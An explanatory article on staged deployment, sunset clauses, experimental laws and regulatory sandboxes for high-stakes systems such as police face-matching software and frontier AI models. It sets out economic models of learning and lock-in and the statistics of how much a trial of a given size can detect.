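# Staged deployment and sunset clauses for high-stakes AI systems

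## What staged deployment, sunset clauses and experimental regimes are

Staged deployment means introducing a system in steps of growing scale, access or autonomy, with a decision before each new step. A sunset clause ends a law, permission or programme on a set date unless someone renews it. Governments, regulators and companies use the two, often together, for systems whose mistakes are serious and whose effects nobody can predict. Examples include software that police use to decide whom to stop, programs that analyse medical scans, new financial products and, more recently, the most capable AI models.

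Both devices are centuries old. The US Constitution limits spending laws for the army to two years. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force Congress to reconsider the army and vote on it in public at least every two years, as Gersen recounts in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). France had experimental laws in the 17th century, according to Ranchordás's *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021), though their purpose was to fit national policy to local customs and budgets. Supporters today make a more ambitious promise, that a government can try something, learn from it and decide afterwards. This requires a trial that produces good enough evidence to decide on, and a system that can be removed when the trial ends.

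### One tool, five arrangements

Suppose a city police force wants software that compares faces on railway-station cameras with a list of wanted people and alerts officers to a match. Some alerts will be false positives, or wrong matches, and each may lead officers to stop an innocent traveller.

The simplest course is a trial period, or pilot, in which the force uses the tool for real for a fixed time so that someone can evaluate it. The chief of police might authorise six months at two stations. The Cabinet Office conceded in its *Testing and piloting services guidance note* (2021) that the word "pilot" has come to mean many different things across the British government. In *Trying It Out*, an earlier review for the same office, Jowell (2003) wanted to reserve the word for rigorous early evaluation, before a policy goes national. According to the research unit PIRU's summary of the review,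 many British pilots failed that standard because nobody evaluated them or because the decision came before the evaluators' report.

Under staged deployment, the force would expand the tool's use in steps. It might start with recorded footage at one station, then turn on live alerts there, and finally extend them across the network. A step can add places, users or functions. Staged deployment has no built-in end date, so it can be used with or without a trial period.

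A sunset clause usually needs a legislature to enact it. Parliament might permit live face matching for three years, after which the permission lapses. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, distinguish clauses under which a law expires automatically from those that make expiry depend on a vote. Some clauses name an event instead of a date. In Australia, legislative instruments, which are rules that officials make under statutes, generally expire after ten years unless the government exempts them or defers the date. A sunset clause does not by itself require anyone to find out whether the law worked. That requires a further provision, and Molloy and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Monitoring clauses require data collection throughout, review clauses require an assessment at a set time of how the law is working, and evaluation clauses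 require a judgement of the whole act against its aims. Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information.

An experimental legal regime is a temporary law that permits a test of something the ordinary rules forbid or do not provide for. For example, a statute might lift a ban on biometric identification in five named cities for two years and require an evaluation. France used this kind of law for algorithmic video surveillance around the 2024 Olympics.

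In a regulatory sandbox, firms test a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time, sometimes under relaxed rules. The applicant would typically be the company that makes the software. Ranchordás's *Experimental Regulations for AI* (2021) explains that a regulator may exempt the firm from specific rules, give it tailored guidance, or tell it in advance how enforcement will work. Under the European Union's AI Act, according to Ruschemeier's *Thinking Outside the Box?*, the firm and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority can suspend testing if serious risks appear. The authority will not fine the firm for breaches of the Act if the firm keeps to the plan and follows guidance in good faith, but the firm remains liable for damage to third parties. A sandbox applies to a few selected firms, whereas an experimental law changes the rules for an entire segment of the population.

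| Arrangement | Who gives permission | What has limits | Who evaluates | If nobody acts on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial period | Police chief or city council | Time, stations | The force, or researchers it hires | Depends on the order and the contract; the software may stay on |
| Staged deployment | Whoever controls the next step | Stations, users, functions | Often the same body | The tool stays at its present step |
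| Sunset clause on a permission | Parliament | Time | Whomever the statute names, possibly nobody | The permission ends |
| Experimental legal regime | Parliament, then regulators acting under the statute | Time, territory, people, the rules set aside | An evaluator under the statute | The ordinary rules return |
| Regulatory sandbox | A regulator | Time, firms, customers | The regulator, with the firm's data | The relief ends; the firm complies or stops |

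These arrangements are easy to combine. A vendor could refine the face-matching tool in a sandbox. Parliament could then pass a three-year experimental law with a sunset clause, and the police could use those three years to deploy the tool in stages, station by station.

### The default rule

The most important feature of a temporary permission is its default rule, which determines what happens if nobody acts. Gersen argues that this is the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws. A permanent law continues until the legislature repeals it, while a temporary one ends unless the legislature extends it. Overriding either default takes a bill, which needs time on the agenda, a majority and, in the United States, the agreement of two chambers and usually a president. The default therefore gives its supporters an advantage, because only its opponents need to pass a bill.

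Gersen's arithmetic shows how much a sunset clause can reduce a law's value to a party that benefits from it, such as the vendor. If the law brings that party a benefit *v* each year, and a benefit one year away is worth a fraction *δ* of the same benefit now, a permanent law is worth *v*/(1 − *δ*). A law that runs for this year and *n* more is worth *v* + *δv* + … + *δⁿv*. With *δ* at 0.9, the permanent law is worth 10*v* and a five-year law about 4.1*v*. These figures leave out any chance of repeal or renewal. If everyone expects routine renewal, the sunset clause doesn't reduce the law's value, and the five-year law is also worth 10*v*.

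If legislators do nothing, a sunset clause on a permission ends use of the system, whereas one on a ban allows it. A 2019 California law barred police from adding facial recognition to officers' body cameras until 1 January 2023. A later bill would have made the ban permanent, according to ACLU California Action, a civil-liberties group that supported it, but the ban lapsed on schedule. The clause did not require anyone to show that the technology had become reliable, and there was reason to doubt that it had. *AB 1034* (2023), an analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cited a 2020 dissertation that found error rates as high as 100 per cent when the person wearing the camera was moving.

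Wu (2023), in *California at Crossroads Over Policing and Facial Recognition*, reported that Democrats were by then split between regulating facial recognition and prohibiting it. When a ban has a sunset clause, such a split makes it more likely that no limits remain, even though both sides want some. A 2023 bill would originally have restored the ban for ten years, but the committee cut this to three so that legislators could reconsider a fast-moving technology. The restored ban would then have expired in January 2027 unless they renewed it.

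Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, recommends sunset clauses for AI regulation because old rules stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. The example is a US requirement to place warning triangles behind a stopped truck, which makes little sense when the truck has no driver. Frazier also proposes sunrise clauses, which delay a rule until the regulator has shown that it can enforce it. The danger in these cases is an outdated restriction, whereas for the face-matching tool it is a permission that nobody re-examines. Which error is worse depends on the system, and a legislature that picks a default takes a position on that question even if it never debated it.

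A default can also apply at the start of a trial. Under the AI Act, a company can apply to test a high-risk system in real conditions outside any sandbox, and the test counts as authorised if the authority does not answer within 30 days. Ruschemeier objects that this puts considerable pressure on the authorities and argues that explicit authorisation should remain the rule.

Defaults do not determine outcomes, though. Gersen mentions two American cases from the same few years. Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons expire, which it could do without having to act. But a majority voted to renew most of the temporary provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, the 2001 anti-terrorism law.

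### What exactly expires

When a law that permits police to use a piece of software expires, they lose the right to use it, but the software remains on their servers. The contract for the software has its own end date, and many contracts renew automatically unless the customer gives notice, so the contract may continue by default after the law lapses. A city could have to pay until December for a tool that became illegal to use in June. When a product approval expires, the manufacturer can't make new sales, but the expiry may not affect units that hospitals or police forces already own.

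*After the sunset*, an article on temporary legislation, shows that a temporary law can also keep influencing how people behave after it lapses, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. After a surveillance trial ends, for example, travellers might still avoid the station where it took place, or officers might still rely on habits they formed there.

Developers usually release AI models with no legal expiry date. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time of its release. Its maker typically runs it on computers it controls and sells access over the internet, so the maker can narrow or withdraw access for everyone at once, though doing so breaks whatever customers have built on the model. The maker loses this ability if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, because anyone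 can then keep a copy.

Companies release general-purpose AI models in stages, for example first to selected partners and later to the public, for several reasons. These models have no fixed list of uses to test, and outside users find abilities and faults that the company's own testers missed. Some abilities, such as finding security holes in software, can help both attackers and defenders, so a company may want defenders to have the model first. Computing capacity is also often short at launch. The company that gains from a wider release usually also decides whether the previous stage went well.

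### Experimental law and its requirements

Ranchordás defines an experimental legal regime as a temporary one that applies to a limited territory or group and is meant to test a new policy or legal solution. It usually takes the form of a derogation, a temporary departure from the general rules. Ranchordás gives the example of a law that lets drivers exceed the speed limit by 20 km/h on certain motorways at weekends, while other roads keep the old limit so that traffic flow and air quality can be compared. The alternative is devolution, in which a central government lets local governments each try their own rules.

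An experimental law deliberately treats people unequally, and European courts and scholars long distrusted such laws for that reason. They now broadly accept them if the experiment has a basis in statute, a time limit, a defined scope and an evaluation that leads the legislature to keep, change or abandon the measure. The French Constitutional Council set out requirements of this kind in 1993. Ranchordás argues from these conditions that the expected learning justifies the unequal treatment, so an experiment too badly designed for anyone to learn from it has neither legal justification nor scientific value.

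Actual experiments often fall short of this. In 2012 the Netherlands deregulated dental prices under an experimental law that covered the whole country at once, which left no comparison group, and political pressure ended the experiment early. In 2019 the French Council of State, the government's legal adviser and highest administrative court, reviewed two decades of French experiments. It found contradictory objectives, poorly chosen samples and measures that authorities extended to everyone before the evaluation. Some experiments served only to support decisions that officials had already made.

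Ranchordás grants that assigning a law to people at random is difficult, though not impossible, and does not ask lawmakers to copy clinical trials. How long an experiment needs to run depends on the effect being studied. Complaints about open discrimination by an AI system may arrive within weeks, while indirect discrimination can take years to show.

### Evidence and reversibility

These legal conditions cover evidence in detail but withdrawal only briefly. A trial of a high-stakes system should pass one test on evidence and another on withdrawal.

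One of the evidence test's four parts is a success criterion, a measurable result set before the trial that decides whether the system stays. For the face-matching tool, it might be at least one arrest of a wanted person per week at each station, with no more than one false alert for every correct one. Without a criterion set in advance, a police force that made few arrests can say afterwards that the purpose was deterrence.

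Another is a control group of comparable people, places or cases without the system, which shows what would have happened anyway. If arrests of wanted people rise by 20 per cent at the trial stations and by 18 per cent at similar stations without the tool, very little of the rise is due to the software. Ranchordás adds that both groups should be observed at the same time, whereas many experimental laws apply to everybody and so allow comparison only with the past.

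The evaluator should be independent, with no stake in the result. The French Council of State would accept an inspectorate, a council of scientists and administrators, or a ministry's evaluation committee, though a ministry's committee is hardly independent when it evaluates the ministry's own programme. The report also has to arrive before the decision, and the British and French reviews both found cases where governments had not waited for it.

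Reversibility is the practical ability to withdraw a system and undo or stop its effects without excessive expense or disruption. Its opposite is lock-in, where withdrawal has become too expensive, disruptive or politically difficult, regardless of the evidence. Technically, the police must be able to switch the tool off without disabling the cameras, and to delete the face data it has gathered. Contractually, the city must be able to leave without a penalty and get its records back. Organisationally, the force must still be able to do the work the old way, which becomes doubtful once it has reassigned the officers who used to watch the platforms.

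The political difficulty depends on who has to take responsibility for withdrawing the tool. After one well-publicised arrest, removing it is much riskier for a minister than keeping it, because the minister could be blamed for the next crime at a station. A sunset clause on the permission helps because the tool loses its legal basis without anyone having to vote against it. The clause doesn't remove the penalty in the contract or bring back the officers who have moved to other jobs.

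## What theory says about trying first and deciding later

### The value of waiting

Economists first worked out the case for deciding later by studying the development of wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop wild land if nobody yet knows how much people will value it untouched and it can't be restored afterwards. They found that a planner who ignores the chance of learning more later tends to develop too soon. Claude Henry, a French economist, reached much the same result in the same year.

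Suppose that developing a valley gains 10 per period if the wilderness turns out to matter little and loses 30 per period if it turns out to be precious. The chance that it is precious is 0.2, so development is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per period on average. Over two periods, building now is worth 4, and committing to build a period later is worth 2. But if the planner will learn after the first period whether the wilderness is precious, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, twice as much as building now, because the planner can then build only if the wilderness matters little. Economists call the extra 6 that learning adds to waiting the quasi-option value, or loosely the option value. Waiting is better here even though the planner cares only about averages and doesn't dislike risk.

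The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the planner could restore the valley, the planner should build at once and stop if the news is bad, for a total of 2 + 8 = 10. If no news were coming, waiting would only lose the first period's 2.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. That assumption is reasonable for a valley but much less so for software that police or doctors use, because much of the evidence about such a system comes from using it. When only use produces evidence, a regulator who waits learns nothing, and a small trial may be the better way to keep options open.

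### A trial in numbers

In a simple two-period example, a system yields 10 per period if it is sound and loses 70 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 0.2. Full deployment now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 70 = −6 in the first period. If there is no way to learn more about the system, the right decision is never to deploy it, which is worth 0.

A trial at one tenth of full scale has a tenth of the expected loss, 0.6. Let *d* be the chance that the trial detects the harm if the system is harmful, and *r* the chance that the authorities then succeed in withdrawing it. In the second period, a sound system goes to full scale, which adds 8 on average. A harmful system subtracts 14 on average unless the trial detects the harm and the authorities withdraw the system, which happens with probability *dr*. The second period is therefore worth 8 − 14(1 − *dr*), and the whole plan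 is worth −6.6 + 14*dr*.

The trial beats never deploying only if *dr* exceeds about 0.47. If *d* and *r* are both 0.6, *dr* is 0.36 and the plan loses about 1.6 on average. Even with perfect detection, the trial is worse than never deploying if withdrawal succeeds less than about 47 per cent of the time. Easy withdrawal doesn't help either if the trial rarely detects harm. If running the trial caused no loss, *dr* would still have to exceed 0.43, because nearly all the expected loss comes from harmful systems that reach full scale after the trial.

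These calculations leave out discounting, which would raise the threshold slightly, and false alarms, which would raise it to 0.53 if the authorities wrongly withdrew one sound system in ten. A more important simplification is the assumption that a harmful system goes to full scale whenever withdrawal fails. If the authorities can't remove the system but can keep it at one tenth of full scale, then with *d* and *r* at 0.6 the plan is worth about 1.5, and the trial is worth running. A reliable limit on expansion can therefore justify a trial even when removal is doubtful.

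### Whether time or use reveals the harm

Economists who have modelled AI adoption disagree about where *d* comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, stay closest to Arrow and Fisher. In their model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to go back. They suggest that secondary schools, for example, might find it impossible to get rid of language models even after learning that the models harm pupils. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however many sectors have switched.

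A sector should adopt the technology once

extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × the loss from being trapped after a disaster.

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. If *η* is zero, the right-hand side is zero and the sector should switch as soon as the new technology is more productive. If *η* is positive, sectors where the possible damage is small should switch first, and the others should follow as *μ* falls.

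Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 per cent initial chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and even odds that a sector gets stuck with the new technology. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8 per cent, it should take almost 60. In this example, adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, while a short delay loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The result reverses in sectors where the possible damage is smaller than the output. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about all these values, so the adoption times are only illustrative.

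By their figures, though, a short trial would probably miss a disaster that takes 20 years to appear on average, since the chance of it appearing within three years is only about 14 per cent. A trial would have to run for nearly 13 years to reach the 47 per cent chance that the worked example requires, even if withdrawal always worked.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that only use reveals harm. In his two-period model, the chance of detecting harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so a rollout to one tenth of the economy has a 10 per cent chance of revealing harm, and full adoption is certain to reveal it. If adoption is reversible, the best first step is therefore either full adoption or none.

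In the worked example, a trial at one tenth has *d* = 0.1 and is worthless, since a clean result barely changes the odds. Full deployment loses 6 in the first period but settles the question, so the second period is worth 8 and the total is 2. Launching everywhere and withdrawing if necessary is therefore better than testing on a small scale or never starting, but only if withdrawal is reliable. The full-scale plan is worth −12 + 14*r*, where *r* is the probability that withdrawal succeeds, so withdrawal has to work at least 86 per cent of the time, even with the whole country already using the system.

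In Gans's separate analysis of irreversible adoption, a partial first step can be best, because a larger rollout reveals more but also locks in more users. If the chance of harm in the worked example were 10 per cent instead of 20, the best first step would be about 64 per cent of full scale. A planner who would otherwise have adopted everywhere becomes more cautious, while one who would otherwise have refused may try a small rollout in order to learn. With these numbers, the small rollout is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is between 12.5 and about 15 per cent, and at 20 per cent no first step is worth taking.

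The right assumption depends on the harm. Misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess without real deployment, according to a summary of Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*. Gans accepts that testing before release works when the test setting behaves like the real one, as it often does for drugs and building materials. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the system. For example, laboratory tests of face-matching software can measure how often it confuses two photographs, but not how officers will treat travellers after many alerts.

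In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for a general audience, Gans recommended small-scale experiments over a pause. His own model of reversible adoption doesn't support that advice. Small experiments make sense only if they reveal more of the harm than would be proportional to their size.

### Developers who are more optimistic than the regulator

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, make that assumption. In their model a developer can first release a system to a limited group, which they call beta testing. The chance that a test with *n* users produces information is (*n*/*κ*)^*α*, where *κ* is the number of users at which information is certain and *α* is less than 1. The smaller *α* is, the more likely a small test is to produce information. If *κ* is the whole population and *α* is 0.5, a test on one tenth produces information 32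 per cent of the time. If producing information counts as detection and withdrawal never fails, the trial in the worked example is worthwhile only if *α* is below about 0.33. Guerreiro and colleagues assume *α* and don't estimate it for any real system. The economic models leave open the statistical question of how much a trial of a given size can detect.

The main concern is that the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. The developer also bears only part of any harm. Economists usually propose a tax in such cases, but neither of the obvious taxes works here. If developers have to pay for damage after it occurs, optimistic ones expect to pay little and release too much. A tax in advance could correct for this by charging optimists more, but the regulator can't observe what developers believe, and every developer would have a reason to pretend to be worried.

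Guerreiro and colleagues show that a two-stage rule avoids the problem. The regulator first either allows full release or caps the number of users. After a capped test, it uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. The rule works even if the regulator does not know the developer's beliefs. Developers would sometimes run such tests voluntarily, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. But in their theoretical model, an unregulated developer tests on too many people and later releases some systems that the regulator would have stopped.

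Guerreiro and colleagues find that if release is irreversible, testing has no value and the regulator should approve or forbid the system based on what it already knows. Gans found that a partial first step could still be worthwhile. The results differ because the two models represent irreversibility differently. Guerreiro and colleagues give the second period no weight, so there is no later decision for a test to inform. In Gans's model, the planner can still decide about everyone who has not yet adopted. That is closer to staged deployment, where an irreversible mistake at two stations leaves the rest of the railway network free of the tool.

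Both models assume that the regulator sees the evidence. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) instead assumes that the developer learns privately as work proceeds, and that the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether there is anything to learn. Under these assumptions, the rule with the best worst-case result is a fixed entry fee, no further charge as development proceeds, and a hard cap.

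The rule treats a developer's pessimism and optimism differently. If a developer becomes worried enough to stop early, the more cautious regulator would also stop, so there is no reason to distort the developer's choice with a tax on each step. A developer's optimism is less reliable. Suppose the developer in the worked example bears only 20 of the 70 lost if the system is harmful. It will want to continue as long as the chance of harm is below one third, but society should stop once it reaches one eighth. Between those two levels, the developer's willingness to continue gives the regulator no reassurance.

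In the worst case, the absence of accidents keeps the developer just confident enough to continue, and without a cap the regulator's losses can grow without limit. The regulator can move the cap, but only in response to what it has learned itself, so a regulator without its own experts has no sound basis for raising it. But the cap also stops developers with excellent private evidence that their system is safe.

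| Model | What reveals harm | Chance that a one-tenth trial detects it | Advice when adoption is hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time | Depends on length; about 14% in three years | Adopt gradually, starting where damage would be small |
| Gans | Use, in proportion to scale | 10% | A partial first step at some levels of risk |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Use, with small tests revealing more than their share | 32% if *α* is 0.5 | Approve or forbid on present knowledge |
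| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Development, seen mainly by the developer | Unknown to the regulator | Cap development; move the cap only on the regulator's own evidence |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms may adopt a technology too fast and in the wrong sectors first. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media platform. A uniform tax delays adoption in every sector but can't change which sector adopts first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider what they call a regulatory sandbox, which allows free use where possible damage is low and bans it elsewhere until a set date. Because this sandbox admits whole sectors rather than selected firms, it is a form of staged deployment. They prove that some version of it improves on leaving firms alone, provided the regulator knows roughly which sectors are dangerous.

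### Why withdrawal gets harder

In these models, the difficulty of going back doesn't depend on how long a system has been in use. Theories of lock-in assume instead that *r* falls as use spreads.

David Collingridge gave the best-known statement of the problem, called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, change has become expensive and slow. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with the motor car was the dust it raised from untarred roads. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting and recommended technologies and decisions that people could correct cheaply after finding a mistake.

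The dilemma can be added to the worked example. Suppose that a one-year trial has a 0.4 chance of detecting harm and a 0.9 chance of successful withdrawal. After two years the chances are 0.65 and 0.75, and after three they are 0.85 and 0.5. The chances of both detecting harm and withdrawing successfully are the products, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.43. Leaving aside the extra cost of a longer trial, only the two-year trial exceeds the threshold of 0.47. The one-year trial is too likely to miss the harm, and after three years withdrawal is too likely to fail. These figures are invented, and Collingridge offered no way of estimating real ones. With other figures, there might be no trial length that meets the threshold.

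W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) describes one mechanism behind the fall in *r*: increasing returns, where a product becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Suppose buyers arrive in random order, and each earlier sale of a product adds 1 to its value for the next buyer. Half of all buyers value product A at 10 more than product B, and the other half value B at 10 more than A. Once A is more than 10 sales ahead, even people who prefer B will buy A, and from then on its lead can only grow. Chance decides which product wins, and the winner may be the one that would have served people worse in the long run.

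A trial gives the product being tested a lead over its competitors. During a pilot of face-matching software, officers learn how to use it, engineers connect it to other databases, and neighbouring forces buy the same product so that they can share lists. All of this makes a replacement less attractive, whether or not the software works.

Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that politics is especially prone to this process. A firm with a poor product may lose customers to a rival, but a public programme often has no rival. Politicians have short time horizons, and the drawbacks of change come before the benefits. People who gain power from an arrangement can also use that power to change the rules in their favour.

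Pierson's last point is about organised beneficiaries. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with much at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Few people depend on the face-matching trial before it begins. A year later, the vendor has revenue to protect, a police unit has staff and a budget, and the minister who approved the trial has a reputation to defend. Most travellers who object lose only a few minutes each, so they have less reason to organise.

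Gans sees a similar danger in AI research. Developers concentrate on a few designs, and by the time a harm appears, the leading design may be so far ahead that regulators have no practical alternative to promote. He cites nuclear power, where military criteria shaped early choices that might have been different if safety and efficiency had come first. He proposes public funding for neglected designs so that an alternative is available.

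Increasing returns don't always lead to a bad outcome. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, and found little good evidence that its rival was better. Growing use can entrench a system that is worth keeping. The theory gives a regulator reason to expect *r* to fall, but no way to estimate how fast.

### Expiry dates and repeated bargaining

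A sunset clause is meant to stop *r* from falling. Gersen argues that such clauses are most useful when legislators are likely to get the first decision wrong, as with newly recognised risks. A renewal date gives them an occasion to use information that did not exist when they first voted. A permanent law does better when the first decision is likely to be right.

Legislators have to keep renewing a temporary law if they want it to last, but this can take more or less effort overall than a permanent law. Gersen separates the effort of enacting a law from the effort of maintaining it, which includes fights over repeal and amendment. A temporary law is probably easier to pass the first time, and it needs little defence if its term is short. Opponents of a three-year law have little reason to spend money on repealing it in the second year when they can wait and block its renewal in the third.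 But at first both sides will treat a ten-year law almost as if it were permanent.

Temporary laws are easier to pass, which is a drawback for trials. *Short-to medium-term residual effects* (2013), a chapter of Frank Fagan's book *Law and the Limits of Government*, lists weaker public opposition among the reasons legislatures make laws temporary. A permission that would have failed as a permanent law may therefore pass as an experiment. If its beneficiaries then organise and alternatives decline, legislators will face a different choice at renewal from the one they would have faced at the start.

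Hamilton also argued that repeated votes would force a coalition behind a harmful policy to hold together at each vote, while the opposition could raise the alarm. Gersen considers this plausible but unproven. Legislators may examine a renewal less carefully than a new law, in which case a bad policy could survive more easily through a series of short extensions.

Repeated votes also mean repeated bargaining, and Gersen notes that a series of short deals may bring legislators more than one long deal. In the earlier example, a permanent law is worth 10*v* to a vendor and a five-year law 4.1*v*. If legislators can obtain a fifth of a law's value in political support, the permanent law brings them 2*v* once. The five-year law brings them about 0.8*v* now and the same again at every renewal. At the same discount rate, the whole series is also worth 2*v*, so repetition alone gains them nothing.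 They gain if the vendor will give up a larger share at renewal, which is likely once it has built a business on the permission.

Each renewal gives the vendor leverage too, because it reopens the text and lets the vendor ask for looser conditions or a wider scope. Opponents, meanwhile, have to raise money and attention again. Hamilton's argument depends on those opponents turning up every time, but Olson's theory suggests that the vendor will find this much easier than they will. Kysar thinks that sunset clauses don't tend to give lawmakers more flexibility.

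Lobbying at renewal can still be useful if it brings out facts. Fagan's book gives this as another reason for temporary laws, since a lobby that needs an extension has to persuade legislators that the law is worth keeping. Vendors will prefer to reveal favourable facts, so lobbying can't replace an independent evaluation. Government agencies face similar pressure. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset review as a bargaining tool that American state legislatures use to gain influence over agencies and limit the executive's influence.

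Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, propose temporary laws as a kind of nudge because their effects may outlast them. A temporary smoking ban, for instance, could let people discover that they like smoke-free bars, and the new habit might survive the ban. This helps if the aim is to change behaviour and leave people free afterwards, but it is a drawback in a trial that is supposed to be reversible.

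## How much a trial of a given size can show

The worked example used an assumed value for *d*, the chance that a trial detects harm. In a real trial, *d* depends largely on how often the harm occurs and how many uses the trial covers, and an evaluator can work out this relationship before the trial starts.

### Rare harms and the rule of three

Suppose face-matching software produces 1,000 alerts during a trial, none of which leads to a wrongful arrest. If every alert has the same chance *p* of causing one, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record over *n* alerts is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p*, the highest rate that still fits the record reasonably well, is the value at which this chance is 5 per cent. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper bound is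 about 3/*n*, or 3 in 1,000 for this trial. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A thousand alerts without a wrongful arrest are therefore compatible with a true rate of 3 wrongful arrests per 1,000 alerts. At that rate, a national rollout with 200,000 alerts would lead to 600 wrongful arrests each year if those alerts were a year's total. A trial needs about three million uses without harm to exclude a harm rate of one in a million, or about 4.7 million uses if one of them causes harm.

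*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the rule when a suspected side effect never appeared in a drug's trials. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated that if none of 1,250 patients developed liver problems, a rate above 2.4 per 1,000 could be excluded. But about 16 cases were expected among these patients even without the drug, so the study added a comparison group of similar size. The rule is most useful for harms that hardly ever occur without the AI system.

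The upper bound on the rate of harm also assumes that somebody notices every harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, when a study reports "zero events", how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they studied for how long. If the police learn of only one wrongful arrest in ten, 1,000 alerts with no known wrongful arrest provide only as much evidence as 100 would if every one were noticed, and the bound rises from 0.3 to 3 per cent.

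In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT traffic. They assumed that their audit would reliably catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, they could exclude rates above about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three alone would have given a limit of 1 in 233,000.

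The same test can give strong evidence about one harm and almost none about another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 per cent of such requests has only a 0.5 per cent chance of completing the test without giving one. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance is 59 per cent.

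This arithmetic helps to settle the disagreement between Gans, who assumed that a trial detects harm in proportion to its scale, and Guerreiro and colleagues, who assumed that small trials detect more than their proportional share. Small trials are likely to find fairly common harms but can easily miss very rare ones. Suppose a system would have a million uses at full scale. If harm occurs once in a million uses, full deployment has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one case and a one-tenth trial has a 9.5 per cent chance, which is close to Gans's assumption. If harm occurs once in 10,000 uses, the one-tenth trial produces ten cases on average and almost certainly at least one.

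### Common outcomes

Most outcomes that matter in a trial also occur without the system, so the evaluator has to detect a difference in how often they occur. Suppose hospitals try a program that warns staff when patients are getting worse, and hope it will cut deaths from 5 to 4 per cent. How many patients do they need to detect that difference?

An outcome that occurs with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 at 5 per cent and 0.0384 at 4 per cent. With *n* patients in each group, the difference between the two observed death rates has a standard error, its typical random variation, of √(0.0859/*n*). A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level counts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80 per cent chance of passing that threshold, which statisticians call 80 per cent power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or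 2.8 in all. Setting 0.01 = 2.8 × √(0.0859/*n*) gives

*n* = 2.8² × 0.0859 / 0.01² ≈ 6,700 patients per group.

Halving the difference a trial must detect roughly quadruples the number of patients it needs, so proving a small improvement takes a large trial. Showing a fall from 5 to 4.5 per cent would take about 28,000 patients per group.

The same formula gives Kaur's figure of about 4,670 requests per model to show that a new AI model has halved a 1 per cent rate of harmful answers. With 520 requests, the chance of detecting that improvement is 23 per cent. A developer whose new model gives no harmful answers to 520 requests can rule out a 1 per cent rate, but usually can't show that the new model is safer than the old one.

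The calculation for hospitals still assumes that patients' outcomes are independent. Patients in one hospital share doctors and equipment, so their outcomes tend to be alike. The intra-cluster correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike they are. If each outcome has variance *σ*², the sum of *m* outcomes from one hospital has variance *mσ*² plus *ρσ*² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of patients. The total is *mσ*² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]. The term in brackets, called the design effect, is the factor by which the number of patients must be multiplied.

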